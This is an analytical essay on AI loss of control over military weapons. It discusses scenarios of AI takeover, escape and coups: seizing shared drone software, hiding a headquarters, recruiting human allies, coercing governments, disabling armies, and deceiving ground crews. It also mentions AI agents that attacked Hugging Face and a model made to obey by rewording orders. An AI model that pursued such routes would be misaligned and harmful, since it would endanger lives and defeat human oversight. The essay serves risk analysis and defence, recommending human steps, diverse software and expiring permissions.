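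In general, weapons that need fewer human steps to launch do less damage each. A drone in a launch station may need only a command, but it carries a small warhead. A land-based nuclear missile can destroy a city, but launching one takes a president and at least four officers. The uncrewed jets that the US Air Force has ordered will fall somewhere in between. Armies chose how many human steps each weapon needs, and they could change that.

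Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grade each loss of control by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. "Deviations" cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. Most of the effects in the table would be deviations. A nuclear launch is hard to classify, because nobody can stop a missile in flight, yet the result might well fall short of extinction.

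### How many weapons an AI could use

A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

**usable weapons = number fielded × share reachable × chance of takeover × share needing no further human step**

A weapon is reachable if the AI can get a message or a program to it. The chance of takeover is the chance that the AI gains control of a weapon it can reach. The last number is the share of weapons that would attack without anyone having to load, fuel, approve or launch them.

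The numbers below are invented to show how the estimate works, and do not describe any real force.

| | Drones | Crewed jets | Nuclear missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number fielded | 100,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share reachable | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| Chance of takeover | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Share needing no further human step | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| **Usable weapons** | **100** | **0** | **0** |

The AI can reach 20,000 of the drones and takes over 1,000 of them, but only 100 of those are charged and armed in a launch station. It also gains control of ten jets on average, none of which can take off without a pilot. If the Air Force replaced these jets with uncrewed ones and kept a tenth of them fuelled and armed, the number the AI could launch would rise from zero to an average of one.

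Removing every human step would raise the expected number of missiles from zero to only 0.005. But this number doesn't account for how much each weapon can destroy. If a missile killed 200,000 people and a drone killed one, 0.005 missiles would mean 1,000 expected deaths, compared with 100 from the drones. The zero in the missile column is therefore the most important number in the table, and it is zero only because a launch requires people with keys and code cards.

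Multiplying averages can also give too low an answer, because the weapons that need no human step are often the easiest to reach. Suppose all 10,000 drones in launch stations are reachable, since their owners launch them remotely, but only 10,000 of the other 90,000 are. The overall share reachable is still 20 per cent, but the AI would now have a 5 per cent chance with each of 10,000 drones that are ready to launch, which gives 500 usable drones instead of 100.

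The estimate covers only the weapons an AI could use by itself at one moment. The bottom row therefore doesn't count a nuclear strike that an AI deceived a president into ordering. The estimate also doesn't cover how many weapons would be left after the first attack.

A more capable AI would mainly raise the chance of takeover. The weapons' owners decide how many to field and what share can operate without a human step, and they can lower both without knowing how capable AI will become.

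### When every drone has the same flaw

The figure of 500 drones is an average, and the actual loss could be very different if the drones share software. If each of the 10,000 drones has its own separate flaws and the AI has a 5 per cent chance of taking each one, it will almost always take between 435 and 565. If all the drones run one program and the AI needs a flaw in that program, there is a 5 per cent chance that it takes all 10,000 and a 95 per cent chance that it takes none.

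| How the flaws are spread | Average loss | Chance of losing any drones | Chance of losing at least half | Chance of losing all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate flaws in each drone | 500 | Practically certain | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Ten different programs, each on 1,000 drones | 500 | 40% | About 1 in 16,000 | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| One program on every drone | 500 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

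An AI trying to seize power would do better against drones that all run a single program, although the army's average loss is the same either way. A flaw in that program could let the AI take all the drones at once. If it had to break into each drone separately and stole 500, the army would still have 9,500 to fight back with. The AI would also be unlikely to get that many, because the army would probably notice the first few dozen break-ins and disconnect the other drones.

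An army that uses a single program can test it more thoroughly. Suppose the extra testing cuts the chance of takeover from 5 to 1 per cent. The average loss then falls from 500 drones to 100. But the army still has a 1 per cent chance of losing every drone, and using ten different programs would almost eliminate that risk. Standardising therefore makes sense for an army that mostly worries about ordinary criminals and spies, but is more doubtful for one that worries about a takeover.

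The US Army's single data layer and Ukraine's pressure to adopt fewer drone systems both move towards the bottom row of the table. Using ten suppliers doesn't necessarily prevent this, because they may all buy the same image model or navigation software.

If the shared program is an AI model, nobody has to break in, and the risk depends instead on how likely the model is to be misaligned. The copies might also act together without exchanging messages if each responded to the same event in the same way.

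### Whether weapons make a takeover easier

One argument for worrying about networked weapons is that an AI with access to them could do great harm with less ability. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, makes a cautious version of this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AIs with roughly human abilities work together to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could succeed.

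He thinks so mainly because there could be so many of them. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that the computing power used to train the first such AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That would be over 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves. The AIs could then earn money to rent more computers.

People could attack or switch off the buildings that hold the AIs' servers, so Karnofsky thinks the AIs would need a headquarters. They might recruit human allies to rent one, or fake a company's records so that its servers seemed to be doing normal work. If AIs already operated many drones and other military equipment, he writes, it "could be pretty straightforward" to defend some territory or strike a deal with a government. They could then build up their forces until people hesitated to attack them, as people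 now hesitate to attack many small countries. He expects AI to end up operating military drones and aircraft, but says the danger does not strictly depend on that.

In this scenario, weapons mainly reduce an AI's need to hide, because with enough of them it might survive the discovery of its headquarters. Without weapons, it would have to keep its headquarters secret for months while buying property and hardware, which would take a great deal of skill.

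Drones would be poor at protecting a data centre. The centre needs outside electricity, which a power company could cut off without going near the building. Five hundred armed drones might keep the police away for a day or two but would not stop an air force. To hold out longer, the AI would have to threaten harm elsewhere, such as an attack on a city if anyone cut the power. A government might give in for a while, but it would spend that time looking for the drones.

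Karnofsky's argument also relies heavily on the AIs working together. Critics object that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. He replies that this balance of power would not protect humans if the AIs had different goals from humans and coordinated against them. That is correct, but it is unclear whether models from rival companies would coordinate. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without being told to, but they all belonged to one company and were taking the same test.

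Whether access to weapons would let a less capable AI do great harm also depends on how much harm counts as great. A single strike already requires very little capability. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia carried a type of computer that students buy for robotics projects.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects roughly 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 800 million people, but still allows eventual recovery. If each of the 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine obtained in 2025 killed one person, the deaths would be less than 0.5 per cent of that number. Drones could affect many more people by wrecking power stations, but of the weapons in these cases, only nuclear ones could directly cause a catastrophe on this scale. Nuclear weapons also require the most steps by humans. Existing weapons have therefore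 made small attacks much easier for a limited AI, but there is far less evidence that they have made a takeover easier.

### Whether a very capable AI would need them

An AI capable enough to seize well-defended weapons might have little use for them, given what else it could do. Karnofsky summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of an AI with "cognitive superpowers", which improves its own design, breaks into software around the world, manipulates people, gets rich quickly and plans better than any human. It also invents weapons that are cheap, quick to build and powerful enough to defeat human armies.

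A contributor to the online forum LessWrong makes a related argument in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion of Vitalik Buterin's doubts about a scenario in which a superintelligent AI kills most or all people. Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, considered the AI's likely tools, such as hacking, biotechnology and persuasion, and concluded that none was sure to work. The contributor replies that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can name. The contributor also argues that Buterin's defences would not help, because AIs would be designing them, and in this scenario all the best AIs are on the same side.

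The claim that a superintelligence would surprise us may well be true, but it doesn't help a government decide what to protect, because it applies equally to every defence. It is also very hard to test, because ruling out one method doesn't rule out an unknown better one.

Bostrom's picture is most relevant to intrusion. Breaking into a nuclear command system is probably harder than stealing a fortune, so an AI that could do it would have plenty of other options. The picture is much less relevant when an AI is given access, because the AI then doesn't need to be able to seize anything. An army could put a fairly ordinary model in charge of a thousand drones because the model was good at assigning targets. If that model was misaligned, the drones would be by far the most dangerous thing it could reach.

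The argument also ignores how long it takes to build weapons. Even if an AI designs a new weapon within hours, making it takes materials, a factory and testing, whereas an army's existing weapons are already usable. Those weapons would matter most while AI was capable enough to misuse them but not yet capable enough to build its own. Nobody knows how long that period would last, and it could be decades or too short to notice.

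Even an AI that didn't want an army's weapons would have a reason to interfere with them, since they could destroy its servers. Karnofsky writes that AIs might infiltrate computers so thoroughly that they could "disable or control most others' equipment". Disabling a weapon is usually much easier than controlling it. The last number in the estimate is also irrelevant to disabling, because an AI could disable a weapon that needs a person to fire it. With the invented numbers above, the AI could use 100 drones and no jets, but disable 1,000 drones and ten jets.

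Requiring a human to approve or carry out some steps doesn't stop an AI from disabling weapons. A pilot can refuse to bomb a city, but can't defend it if the jet's software won't start. The worst case is again the one where all 10,000 drones run the same program, because an army that lost them all at once would be in serious trouble even if the AI never launched any. Disarming its opponents may be the main advantage a very capable AI would gain from access to networked weapons.

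### RAND on nuclear war and extinction

A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND tested the most extreme claim about AI and nuclear weapons, that an AI could use them to kill everyone. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would want to.

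Michael Vermeer, who led the work, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, because humans are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The team assumed that a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the species.

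RAND could not rule out extinction from two other threats: engineered pathogens and the deliberate manufacture of very powerful greenhouse gases. Causing extinction by either means would be extremely hard.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists the RAND report's three scenarios for how AI could lead to nuclear use. A government could deliberately give AI a role in its nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI could take control without permission. These correspond closely to granted access, influence through people and intrusion. The report found "no plausible way" for any of them to cause extinction. It also notes that an attacker might combine methods, such as by firing nuclear weapons at places that had survived a pandemic.

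An AI would need four things to succeed at extinction, according to Vermeer:

- the aim of causing it
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to support it

Access to weapons is part of only one of these, so an AI that had seized every missile would still be far from able to kill everyone. Even so, Vermeer calls a nuclear war started by an AI cataclysmic, and it would easily meet Grey and Segerie's definition of a catastrophe.

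The campaign group Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND used the wrong threshold, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing everybody. German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. The group argues that once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked to cause extinction. It also points out that RAND's full report treats two of its routes to nuclear use, deception and unauthorised control, as serious risks.

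A takeover would need far fewer deaths than extinction, as the objection says, but the figure from Rotterdam is misleading because Germany already had an army in the Netherlands when it bombed the city and could occupy the country afterwards. Britain did not surrender despite much heavier bombing of London, partly because no German army had crossed the Channel. An AI with missiles but no way to police a country would be in a position more like Germany's when it bombed London.

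Vermeer does not think the risk justifies stopping AI development. His recommendations include AI safety research and fewer nuclear weapons. Having fewer weapons would reduce the damage from a launch, whether an AI, a faulty chip or a president caused it.

### Weapons without people to maintain them

RAND's last requirement applies to much smaller attacks too. People do nearly all the work of fueling, arming and repairing weapons. An AI that seized a fleet of uncrewed jets could use the fuel and missiles already on board. After that it would need ground crews, and most of them would presumably stop work once they knew what had happened. The AI's own computers also need people. According to The Sociable, the RAND report says that if an AI killed enough people, the infrastructure it depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

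This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI could fight a long war alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could carry out an attack that ends before the fuel runs out. An AI that wanted two nuclear powers to fight each other would only need to deceive one of them for a few minutes, and a threat can work without any shots being fired.

It also assumes that the ground crews know who is giving the orders. A mechanic at an air base gets a list of jobs on a screen and rarely has a reason to ask who wrote it. If an AI controlled the system that issued the list, the base could keep fuelling and arming its aircraft for some time. The deception would fail when someone telephoned headquarters, or perhaps later if the AI also controlled the telephones.

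Some people might knowingly keep working for an AI. Karnofsky expects AIs to recruit allies with money, threats and promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. Occupying armies have found people willing to keep railways and other services running. An AI could probably find such people too, but it would need enough with the right skills in the right places.

The need for maintenance therefore limits an AI that kills or frightens away its workers much more than one that leaves an organisation running and quietly takes over its leadership. Robots that could repair aircraft and power stations would weaken the limit further. Karnofsky imagines AIs working with people to build large numbers of robots that contain hidden ways for the AIs to take control. This would take years and be hard to keep secret, but armies and companies may build the robots for their own reasons.

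### Soldiers who can refuse

Anyone who wants to seize a country by force has so far needed soldiers, who can refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that replacing soldiers with machines would remove this obstacle. On this view, the most important change is political, because a small group or an AI could use loyal machines to take power.

To see why refusal matters, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a coup needs 100 crews to follow an illegal order and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If the crews decide independently, the chance that none refuses is about 1 in 38,000. If one program operates all 100 vehicles, there is only one decision, and anyone who can change the program can determine it for every vehicle, just as a flaw shared by all the drones would affect them all.

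Soldiers watch each other when deciding whether to join a coup, so once a few units have joined, many others may follow. A coup can also succeed even if some crews refuse, and soldiers have carried out many terrible orders. Their ability to refuse is therefore an unreliable protection, but it can stop an order that nobody foresaw.

Armed forces have sometimes deliberately designed weapons to work even if some personnel refuse orders. American land-based missiles, for example, can be launched even if most of a squadron's crews refuse. This is sensible, because an enemy should not be able to count on a few doubtful officers to prevent a launch, but it also reduces the number of people a usurper would have to win over.

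People still have to prepare automated weapons, so they keep some chance to refuse. But a soldier who arms a drone in March has no illegal order to refuse if the coup takes place in April. Refusing to rearm the drone afterwards would still help, unless the coup had already succeeded.

An army could also train its AI to refuse illegal orders. A model that did so consistently might be better than a frightened conscript. But its owners could update the model to stop refusing, and the Vals AI study suggests that a user might get it to obey just by describing the order differently.

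A human who used AI to seize power might lose it to the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotter would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it at the same time, so a misaligned AI could take power for itself with very little effort. The commenter accepts that a successful human coup would also be evidence that the AI was following instructions, since it was able to take over a country and still handed power to the person who had asked for it.

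This argument depends less than the others on what AI will be able to do. It requires an army with enough machines to overcome whoever resists and a way to change the machines' orders from one place, but not an AI that can break into missile systems or invent new weapons. No army seems to have both yet. The uncrewed jets that the US Air Force plans to buy could do enormous damage but could hardly guard ministries or arrest members of parliament. Controlling a country would take large numbers of machines on the ground, or soldiers and police willing to help.

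### Smaller wars

Armies are more likely to remove human steps because they are losing a war than to make a coup easier. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines whether wars other than direct ones between great powers, including civil wars and proxy wars between great powers, make loss of control more dangerous. The paper cites a count of 61 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

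It describes three ways in which such wars could matter:

1. **Pressure to deploy.** A country short of time and soldiers may use an AI system before anyone has tested it properly. This is more likely if safety measures make the system slower or less capable.
2. **More powers for AI.** In a long war, a weakened government may use AI to replace missing officials and officers. A misaligned system would then have more information and authority.
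3. **Harder detection.** When many AI systems and people interact in a war, it is harder to see that something has gone wrong, to work out which system caused it, and to stop it.

Kempkey and colleagues call this the most speculative part of their paper and do not quantify it. All three mechanisms also depend on smaller countries or armed groups obtaining AI capable enough to be dangerous. They might get it from open models or from a great power that wants to test its technology. The effect could reverse if AI supported human officers instead of replacing them, or if it helped people monitor the war.

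The war in Ukraine gives the first mechanism some support, since jamming has pushed both sides to let drones finish attacks without a pilot. This is evidence that armies under pressure give up human control of individual weapons, but because these drones run narrow programs, it is much weaker evidence that armies would hand a whole campaign to a general-purpose agent.

Smaller wars could also draw in the great powers. No proxy war turned into a direct war between them during the Cold War, but Kempkey and colleagues think this was because leaders managed the danger, sometimes only just. Those leaders had hours to make decisions and could talk to each other. AI may shorten that time and make the information leaders receive less reliable. Kempkey and colleagues judge it likely overall that more small wars would raise the chance of a great-power war as AI improves. They are confident about the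 direction of such changes but make no claim about their size.

Stix and colleagues distinguish the setting in which an AI system works, the tools it could use and its permission to use them. A targeting model, for example, may be connected to a launch station but lack permission to launch. They recommend that an army give a system only the tools and permissions its task requires, and they warn that a future AI might talk an ill-informed user into granting it more.

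In the longer term, they expect owners to give AI more access as it becomes more useful, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability" in which a misaligned or merely faulty system could cause a loss of control. A network of armed drones waiting for a remote command would be a small example of this. A malfunction could launch the drones even if the AI running them had no hidden aims.

In a war, it is easier to grant permissions than to take them back. An officer has a good reason to let an AI launch interceptors by itself during a missile attack, but that reason may still seem good a month later, when people have forgotten how they did the job before. One simple remedy is to make each permission expire after a fixed time unless a named officer renews it. The AI would then lose its access by default, whereas in most computer systems someone has to remember to remove it.
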